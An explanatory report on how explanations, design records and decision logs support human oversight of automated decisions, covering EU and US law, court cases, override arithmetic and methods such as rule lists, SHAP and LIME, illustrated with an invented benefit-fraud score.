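# Explanations and Design Records as Tools for Human Supervision of Automated Decisions

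## What explanations, design records and human supervision are

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely settles through a score or recommendation. Lenders, benefit offices, employers and hospitals use such systems to grant credit, check claims, sort applicants and read scans. Some of these systems learned their behaviour from data, while others follow rules that people wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) polices how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers both kinds of system, treating a system as automated whether or not it contains AI.

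The words "largely settles" are needed because many systems only recommend a decision. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Where staff rely that heavily on a recommendation, the EDPS advises the organisation to treat the system as if it made decisions on its own.

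Laws increasingly require that a person supervise automated decisions. The overseer is the person assigned to check a system's outputs, with the power to change or stop them. An override is an overseer's decision that departs from the system's output. Explanations and design records are supposed to make this supervision possible. Explanations describe what the system did, and design records preserve the choices people made when they built and ran it.

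### The overseer's task

An overseer has to notice a wrong output, know what to do instead, and have the power and time to do it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer has "causal power" over the system or its effects, and "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and pick a remedy. The overseer also needs self-control, which a bored or exhausted person lacks, and intentions that fit the role. A racist official who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly has the power and knowledge but is not a good overseer, because the official's intentions don't fit the role.

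Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give an overseer power, such as a broken stop button or interventions that the workplace ignores by default.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for noticing a problem. Signs of the problem have to reach the overseer in time, she has to pick them out from everything else on the screen, and she has to interpret them correctly. A radiologist may have the right scan open and still miss a discrepancy, or she may see it and dismiss it as a quirk of the machine.

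Time also limits human supervision. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### A benefit score

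An invented example will help with the rest. A city flags benefit claims for investigation when a score reaches 0.50. The score is

Score = 0.10 + 0.15A + 0.10B + 0.05C + 0.30AB

where A is a late income report, B a recent change of address and C a shared household. Each is 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not, so the last term adds 0.30 only when a late report and a move occur together. A claimant with A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0 scores 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.65, and the system flags him. Without that pairing no claimant can score above 0.30.

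Suppose the claimant's report was late because the city sent its reminder to his old address. His claim is valid, so the flag is a wrong output. The overseer is a benefits officer who has a few minutes to review the file.

### What each tool contains

The city's score is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to see how its inputs produce its output. The officer can see from the formula that the late report and the move together contributed most of the score. Many systems combine far more inputs in ways nobody can follow. For those, developers rely on a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output produced afterwards by a separate method. One common form, feature attribution, divides an output among the inputs. It is not obvious how to divide the 0.30 that belongs to A and B jointly. A counterfactual explanation names a small change in the inputs that would have changed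 the output, such as an income report that arrived on time. Because the method is separate from the model, a post-hoc explanation can be inaccurate. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the score will not mention the reminder letter, because the letter is not an input. The explanation can show the officer that lateness mattered, which may prompt her to ask why the report was late, but the fact that clears the claimant is in the city's mailing records.

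Somebody decided that a late report and a move should count for much more together than apart, and somebody set the threshold at 0.50. These are design choices, meaning decisions by the builders that shape outputs, such as what to predict, which data to use or where to set the threshold. A design record is the set of documents that state the design choices, the alternatives, the reasons and who decided. The officer's manager could use a good design record to find out whether anybody had considered that moving house can itself make a report late. The manager could not learn this from the formula alone, because it contains the number 0.30 but not the reason for it.

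A decision log is narrower. It records the inputs, model version, output, explanation shown, and the overseer's action and reason for a single case. Logs let others check the overseer as well as the system. However, Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand when they doubt they could justify changing it.

### Single cases, running systems and later reviews

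The officer with the flagged claim is supervising a single case. The EDPS regards this real-time check as potentially the most consequential kind of supervision because she can act before the flag has any effect. Someone else might monitor the running system for a jump in flags from one district or a slow rise in errors. An auditor or a court might review the whole system long afterwards.

Writers classify human supervision in slightly different ways. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human as "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. Gaube and colleagues classify it by layers of an organisation. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, a developer watches for declining performance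 and retrains the model, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports. The compliance officer's role is defined more by its purpose, enforcing rules and contracts, than by when it happens. One person can also hold several roles, as when the radiologist fixes a single error and also reports a pattern of errors.

An explanation concerns one output, so it mainly helps an officer judge a single case. Explanations help much less with monitoring, because a system can flag one group of claimants far too often while every individual explanation looks sensible. The monitor needs to see many decision logs together and have something to compare them with. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a person on the loop needs a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one. A design record can help supply that signal if the builders wrote down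 what error rate they expected and for which population.

Later review depends almost entirely on records, because by then the people who built the system may have left and the model may have changed. A reviewer can regenerate an old explanation only if the log contains the inputs and the model version, and can judge the choice of threshold only if someone wrote down the reason for it. Records can also be useful earlier. If the city's design record contained a warning that the score ignores misdirected post, the officer would want to read it before anything else.

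### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to say what human supervision is for. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people felt that putting a human somewhere in the process was not enough. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* raises the concern that involving a person guarantees little if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

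In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Their example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results on the pictures it had, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefit score has a similar flaw. The city investigates a claim because it may be false, but the claim stays flagged even when a misdirected letter explains the late report and removes that reason.

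One such case does not prove a lack of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold of reliability, which varies by use.

The second condition, "tracing", requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may hold them answerable for it. In one military example, the programmers know the machine's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. They all mean well, but none of them satisfies the condition. A benefit office could easily end up in the same position, with an analyst who knows that the 0.30 was a guess and a manager who answers for the flags without knowing it. A design record is the obvious way to get the analyst's knowledge to the manager, but it only helps if the manager reads it.

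*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies both tests to a denial of food at an Indian ration shop that used Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The system did not respond to the country's constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the refusal.

The main dispute is over whose reasons a system must respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful control and still serve bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is culpable because he is in control of it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) sets out an opposing view, that the system must respond to the reasons people ought to have, not just those that happen to move its principal. If the city's real motive were to hit a quota of investigations, the first view could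 count a score that served this motive as controlled, and the second would not. The first view seems more useful for assigning blame, and the second for deciding whether a claimant has any protection.

Neither view provides a numerical measure. *Meaningful human control* (2021) criticizes the two conditions for remaining high-level requirements and tries to turn them into properties engineers can build.

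### What an overseer is worth

Policy documents have the same problem. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), policies treat oversight as meaningful when the person is allowed to override the system, understands it, and does not simply rely on it. They give no standard for deciding whether a particular arrangement meets these conditions. Yes-or-no decisions at least have a simple measure of the result.

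Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, supply the bookkeeping. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always produces the right decision, and overriding a right one always produces a wrong decision. So the change in accuracy is the share of cases with correct overrides minus the share with mistaken ones. Let p be the system's error rate. Let h be the correct override rate, the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and f the mistaken override rate, the share of its right outputs that she overrides. Then

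change in accuracy = p·h − (1 − p)·f

If p = 0.10, h = 0.40 and f = 0.05, the overseer catches 40% of the errors and leaves 95% of the good decisions alone. Out of 1,000 outputs, she corrects 40 of the 100 wrong ones but spoils 45 of the 900 right ones. The change is 0.04 − 0.045 = −0.005, so her supervision lowers accuracy from 90% to 89.5%.

She improves accuracy only if her ratio of h to f exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is 9 for this system. Her ratio is 8. With a worse system, at p = 0.30, the same two rates would raise accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. So p must be the error rate among the outputs she sees. If the city's officer reviews only flagged claims, and many flags are wrong, she may help a great deal even though the system is right about most claims overall.

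Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, which a benefit office might reject. If the benefit of correcting a wrong output is more than one-eighth greater than the harm of spoiling a right one, this overseer does more good than harm overall.

Overriding a model can reduce accuracy. In the lie-detection experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy were only 76% accurate themselves. By the formula, they made about fourteen more mistaken overrides than correct ones per hundred cases.

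How often an overseer overrides a system is a poor guide to whether the overrides improve accuracy. The overseer above overrides 85 outputs out of 1,000, which would raise accuracy by 8.5 percentage points if all 85 were wrong and lower it by the same amount if all were correct. Schoeffer and colleagues do derive one firm limit. If a system is 90% accurate, overriding more than 20% of its outputs must lower accuracy, because only 10 outputs in every 100 are wrong and overrides of correct outputs will outnumber corrections.

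Learning h and f themselves requires finding out which outputs were wrong, which is expensive. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between simple checklists that may be ineffective and empirical tests that consume a lot of resources.

Definitions vary between studies too. In this terminology, overreliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. An overseer with h = 0.40 therefore overrelies on 60% of the wrong outputs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists a measure that instead counts how often people abandon a correct initial decision because of the system's advice. This measure requires people to make a decision before they see the output, so it can't be applied to the city's officer, who sees the flag first.

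The formula implies that an explanation improves on the system's own accuracy only if it helps the overseer tell wrong outputs from right ones. Making her more trusting or more suspicious of all outputs is not enough, as some invented variations on the same overseer show (p = 0.10 throughout).

| Effect of the explanation | h | f | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.005 |
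| She overrides half as often, right or wrong | 0.20 | 0.025 | −0.0025 |
| She overrides twice as often, right or wrong | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.010 |
| She catches more wrong outputs and spoils no more right ones | 0.60 | 0.05 | +0.015 |

In the second row, accuracy is higher than with no explanation, so a study that measured only accuracy would report a success, even though the overseer now misses 80% of the errors. Schoeffer et al. make the same point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* about people whose overrides are unrelated to whether the system is right. These people can raise expected accuracy just by blindly following the system more.

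*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight. Psychologists use this theory to distinguish between a person's ability to tell a signal from noise and their readiness to report a signal. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used the theory to reanalyse experiments in which people received AI advice, including 16 conditions with explanations. It found no clear overall gain in people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

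Some kinds of help may do better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking study, tested several ways of presenting an AI assistant's work on claims where the model was unsure. Showing people only the evidence the assistant had gathered, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the model had judged correctly. On claims the model had got wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that was not significant. The nearest equivalent for the benefits officer would be the address on the reminder letter.

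## What laws and courts require

In the benefit example, the claimant knows that the city sent the reminder to his old address, but the officer does not. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people like the claimant find out how an automated decision about them was made. It does not require an organisation to explain the system to the employee who checks it, such as the officer. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does contain such a duty, but it will not start before December 2027.

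### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

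Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person who asks to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, along with the significance and likely consequences of those decisions.

Together the two articles give organisations an incentive to put an employee at the end of the process, because they can then argue that their decisions are no longer "solely" automated. If the argument succeeds, Article 22 no longer applies and the claim to an explanation becomes much weaker, because Article 15(1)(h) guarantees the information only for decisions that Article 22 covers. The city could then have to tell the claimant less because an officer had glanced at his file. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide how much an overseer must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated.

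### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks scores that estimate how likely customers are to repay. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weights secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

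The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter a contract. The judges were worried that applicants would otherwise fall into a gap in protection. The lender would have to explain the score but couldn't, since only the agency knew how it was calculated, and the agency would have no duty to explain it because the lender had made the decision.

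Article 22 therefore still applies when a bank employee signs the refusal, if the refusal depends mainly on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges did not specify how often a lender may follow scores before it "draws strongly" on them, and a figure might not help much. The overseer in the earlier arithmetic follows 915 of every 1,000 outputs, which looks like strong reliance, but 855 of those 915 are right, so she should follow them.

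### What an explanation must contain

The leading case on the content of explanations began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had broken the GDPR by giving the customer neither meaningful information about the assessment's logic nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. The court that had to enforce this finding was unsure what the company must do in practice, so it referred the question to the Court of Justice.

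The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 27 February 2025. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The customer must be able to understand and challenge the decision.

The law requires a concise and intelligible explanation. A company does not provide one merely by handing over a complex algorithm or describing every step of the process in detail.

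The judges suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the benefit example, the city could tell the claimant that it investigates scores of 0.50 and above, that his was 0.65, and that it would have been 0.20 if his income report had arrived on time or 0.25 if he had not moved. He can then see which fact to dispute without knowing the formula. He can reply that the report was late because the city used the wrong address, which the officer's screen didn't show.

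The words "actually applied" in effect legally require explanations to be faithful. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025) doubts that complex models can meet this requirement and argues that fully automated decisions should use only interpretable models, because post-hoc explanations may inspire misplaced trust. The Court of Justice did not require interpretable models. Douglas's argument also seems weaker against the kind of explanation the judges had in mind, because a company can check a statement such as "with an on-time report you would have scored 0.20" by rerunning the model on the changed data. It is stronger against feature attributions, which have no equally simple check.

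Companies often reply that the logic is a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not exclude access as a general rule when a trade secret is involved. The same credit model may therefore need a short explanation for the customer and a complete one for a judge, who will probably want an expert to read it.

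All of this concerns how a person's data led to a result. The judgment gives the claimant no obvious right to see the city's reasons for choosing 0.50 as its threshold.

### Human review that counts

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated because its employees had reviewed the flags, and a lower court had accepted that argument in 2021.

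The appeal judges described the human role in Uber's decisions as little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The judges applied Article 22 of the GDPR and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the logic of the decisions.

Uber lost this point largely for lack of proof. A company that wants to rely on its overseers needs evidence of what they did, most naturally a decision log that includes their reasons. Those reasons have to be real, because a log of an employee clicking "confirmed" 500 times a day doesn't show that the employee considered each decision.

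The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has since tried to distinguish real review from symbolic review. Its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025) starts from European guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The draft sets out questions about people, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority does not want organisations to use them as a checklist, because not every question fits every process.

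The most useful questions are whether assessors have, or can get, more information than the algorithm, and whether they may disregard, add to or correct the data. If an assessor has no discretion to judge whether other facts matter, the assessment may not be meaningful, and the authority thinks the decision could still count as solely automated.

In one of its examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the assessor sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In others, a misplaced comma makes an amount look like fraud, and an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. An explanation of the algorithm would not be enough to reveal any of these errors, because the assessor also needs an outside fact or some common sense. The benefits officer passes this part of the test if she can open the city's mailing records,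 but she probably fails if her screen shows only the score and its inputs, however good the explanation of the score.

Part of the draft discusses pressure on the people who review algorithmic decisions. An interviewer who believes that a candidate lacks leadership qualities may start to doubt that impression because an algorithm scored the cover letter a 9. In another example, an intermediary handling insurance claims instructs both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favor too often. The assessors are formally allowed to override the algorithm, but their instructions bias them in the same direction as the software. The authority also concedes that assessors have biases of their own, so giving them more to consider does not always improve decisions.

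Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published the finished guidance in July 2025. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a decision. The authority did not settle other disputed terms in Article 22, such as when an outcome is a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly.

This guidance matters a good deal to public bodies. In earlier advice to the Dutch government, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) said that they may use automated risk scoring to select cases without a specific law, provided that a person then meaningfully assesses whether any action should follow. They must also investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. The city's arrangement is almost identical, so its legality would depend on whether the officer can make a meaningful assessment in a few minutes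 per file.

### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Together, they must make the system understandable to several different people.

| Duty | Who must be able to understand | What they must be able to understand |
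|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Regulators and the bodies that certify systems | How the system works, the main design choices and the reasons for them |
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider, deployer and investigators | What happened while the system was running |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Deployer | Purpose, accuracy, known limits and how to read the outputs |
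| Human oversight (Article 14) | Overseer | The system's abilities and limits, its output, and the pull of automation bias |
| Deployer's duties (Article 26) | Overseer and affected people | The overseer needs competence, training, authority and support; affected people must learn that the deployer is using the system on them |
| Right to explanation (Article 86) | Affected person | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

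The technical documentation comes closest to a design record. Providers must keep it for ten years, but for the authorities' use. The overseer depends on the instructions for use, which she gets from her employer. A warning in the documentation about misdirected post would reach the benefits officer only if the provider repeated it in the instructions and the city passed it on.

The Act also requires less than a full decision log. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and the logs must help them trace risks and monitor the system. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, and those logs must identify the people who verified a match. A credit system's log need not include the explanation an overseer saw or her reason for agreeing.

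The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording on oversight, which requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand its capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These provisions describe what overseers should be able to do, but do not set a share of wrong outputs that they must catch. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

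Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. Laws seldom name a psychological tendency. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the duty falls on the provider, although task design and workplace conditions also cause the bias. They question whether lawmakers should require awareness when they could regulate the bias itself, and they would like technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI. Enforcement also looks difficult. An authority can check that a bank told its staff about automation bias, but it would struggle to prove that a loan officer was unaware of it when making a particular decision.

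### The right to explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer who makes a decision about them "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the article does not require the decision to be based solely on the system's output, adding a human reviewer does not remove the right.

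Under the Act's recitals, as reproduced by Springlex, the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it adds less to the GDPR than it seems to. AlgoSoc argues that this may limit its practical effect. Since SCHUFA, the GDPR has covered many decisions that a person merely signs, so Article 86 matters most where an overseer did real work. In those cases, the "main elements of the decision" should arguably include what she considered and why she agreed with the system, which a deployer would find hard to supply without good decision logs. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026), which campaigned for the article, wants the explanations to be good enough for consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

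### Dates and pending changes

Most of these duties have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

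Systems already on the market before the rules start will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank could run an unchanged credit model for years without meeting Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act is not meant to cover systems that only execute rules people wrote, so a simple formula like the city's might fall outside it, though the GDPR has no such limit.

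The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The European Union postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in another chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 seems to stand. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave that date in a consumer manual before the Omnibus. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. A deployer could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

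The Omnibus also weakened the general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of AI must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The separate requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent and trained remains, but it takes effect when the other postponed duties do.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change too. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a client alert from the law firm White & Case, describes the Omnibus as one part of a package that the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. Another part would amend the GDPR so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

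National governments also seem to have had doubts. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed their final position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the European Parliament come next. Article 22 keeps its original wording until those talks produce a law.

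### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law is narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify a rejected applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must give the specific reasons for the rejection or tell the applicant how to obtain them. These must be the principal reasons and match factors the lender actually considered or scored, so the law again requires explanations to be faithful. A lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

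The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the benefit score were a credit score, the notice could say only "late income report" and "recent change of address". The applicant would know what to dispute, but not that either fact alone would have been harmless. They would learn this if the lender disclosed how different personal data would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested.

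The American duty to give reasons applies whether software or a loan officer refused the loan, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding a token reviewer, as it might under Article 22. The rules require reasons that the applicant can understand and leave it to the applicant to act on them. They do not provide a right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

### What the texts assume about overseers

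The European rules rely on overseers and mostly treat competence, authority and information as enough to make supervision work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) questions this in its 2025 paper, which it does not offer as a legal interpretation. Among other assumptions, the paper disputes that operators have real authority to decide. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Even operators with formal power may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

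The paper also disputes the assumption that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. A benefits system can keep processing a case with contradictory income records unless its builders gave it a way to stop and alert someone. People and machines don't automatically make up for each other's weaknesses either. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automated system pushed the nose down unexpectedly, pilots with too little training and information struggled to override it, and two aircraft crashed.

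The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. This test is stricter than the one in the Uber case. An overseer with training, authority and access to every file may override outputs often enough that her review is clearly more than symbolic. But if her overrides lower accuracy, as in the earlier calculation, her involvement is not meaningful by the EDPS definition. Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 explicitly requires an organisation to measure whether its overseers improve decisions.

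Article 14 also rests on the assumptions that an overseer who knows about automation bias will resist it, and that one who can interpret an output can tell when it is wrong. In the case of the misdirected reminder, interpreting the output correctly would not be enough to reveal the error. Experiments are needed to determine whether awareness or explanations raise the rate of correct overrides, but lawmakers wrote both into the Act without setting a result that either must achieve.

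## How explanation methods work and where they mislead

European law requires outputs that an overseer can interpret and explanations of what a system actually did, but it prescribes no method for producing either. Developers can build an interpretable model, or keep a complicated one and add a post-hoc explanation. The second option is convenient because it puts no limits on the model.

### Models a person can read

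The simplest interpretable models are rule lists and scorecards. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of each for predicting whether someone will be arrested again. The rule list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use.

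The scorecard adds one point for two or more prior arrests and one for an age of 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for an age of 40 or over. A 22-year-old with only two ordinary arrests on record scores 2, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years. At a score of 0, the risk is 26.9%. A parole officer can check the sum by hand and see that it does not include the seriousness of the latest crime.

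These models stay short because the algorithm penalises length. It looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but it took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

A short decision tree applies one test at a time until it reaches a prediction. A tree with two tests reproduces the city's flags from the earlier example. It checks whether the income report was late and, if so, whether the claimant recently moved. Only claimants who meet both conditions can reach 0.50, so a shared household never changes whether a claimant is flagged, even though it has a weight in the formula.

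Data with dozens of numerical inputs often need something more flexible. The explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released at Microsoft, produces its output as a sum:

output = base + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of inputs

Each f is a curve the algorithm learns from data. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023) explains that the algorithm adjusts one input's curve at a time during training, in very small steps, so that the order of the inputs does not matter. A user can look at each curve separately. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) plots one for a lung measurement in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, and a doctor could check whether the predicted risk rises where it should. The benefit score has the same form, and its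 only term for a pair of inputs is 0.30AB.

Even a model of an interpretable type can be hard to read. Koike (2026) reports in *BAM* that the learned charts for pairs of inputs can be so jagged that nobody can check them against what they know of the subject. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, likewise considers regressions and decision trees interpretable only if they don't have too many inputs.

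### Dividing a score among its inputs

The most common form of feature attribution uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied it to models under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The method compares the claimant with a reference case. It switches the inputs from the reference values to the claimant's one at a time, records how much the score changes at each step, repeats this for every possible order, and averages each input's changes.

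A reference claimant with A = B = C = 0 scores 0.10 and the flagged claimant scores 0.65, which leaves 0.55 to divide among the features. If the late report is added first, it adds 0.15 and the move then adds 0.40. If the move is added first, it adds 0.10 and the late report then adds 0.45. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.30 for the late report and 0.25 for the move. The household contributes 0 because it is the same for both claimants. In effect, the method splits equally the extra 0.30 that appears only when the late report and the move occur together.

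With M inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the claimant's values and the rest have the reference values. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula satisfies three reasonable conditions. The shares must add up to the output, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall when a change to the model increases its contribution.

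SHAP is more arbitrary than the proof makes it look, because somebody still has to choose the reference. Suppose the city compares the claimant with residents of a new housing estate, all of whom recently moved (B = 1). The reference score is now 0.20. Adding the late report raises it by 0.45, and the move contributes nothing because the residents moved too. The move used to account for nearly half of the explanation and now accounts for none of it, although neither the model nor the claimant has changed.

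SHAP normally averages such answers over many reference cases. If a fifth of the reference claimants had moved and none had reported late, the shares would be 0.33 and 0.20.

An overseer might instead remove one fact at a time and see how the score changes. Removing the late report lowers the score by 0.45, and removing the move lowers it by 0.40. Both numbers are correct, but they sum to 0.85, more than the 0.55 to be explained, because each includes the full joint effect of 0.30. An officer who read them as shares of the 0.55 would overstate the contribution of both facts.

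For a model with twenty inputs, there are more than a million subsets of inputs, so software estimates the shares from a sample. The software also commonly assumes that the inputs are independent, so it may run the model on people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment.

### LIME and image heatmaps

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one around a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the complicated model on each, and fits a short weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies that resemble the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

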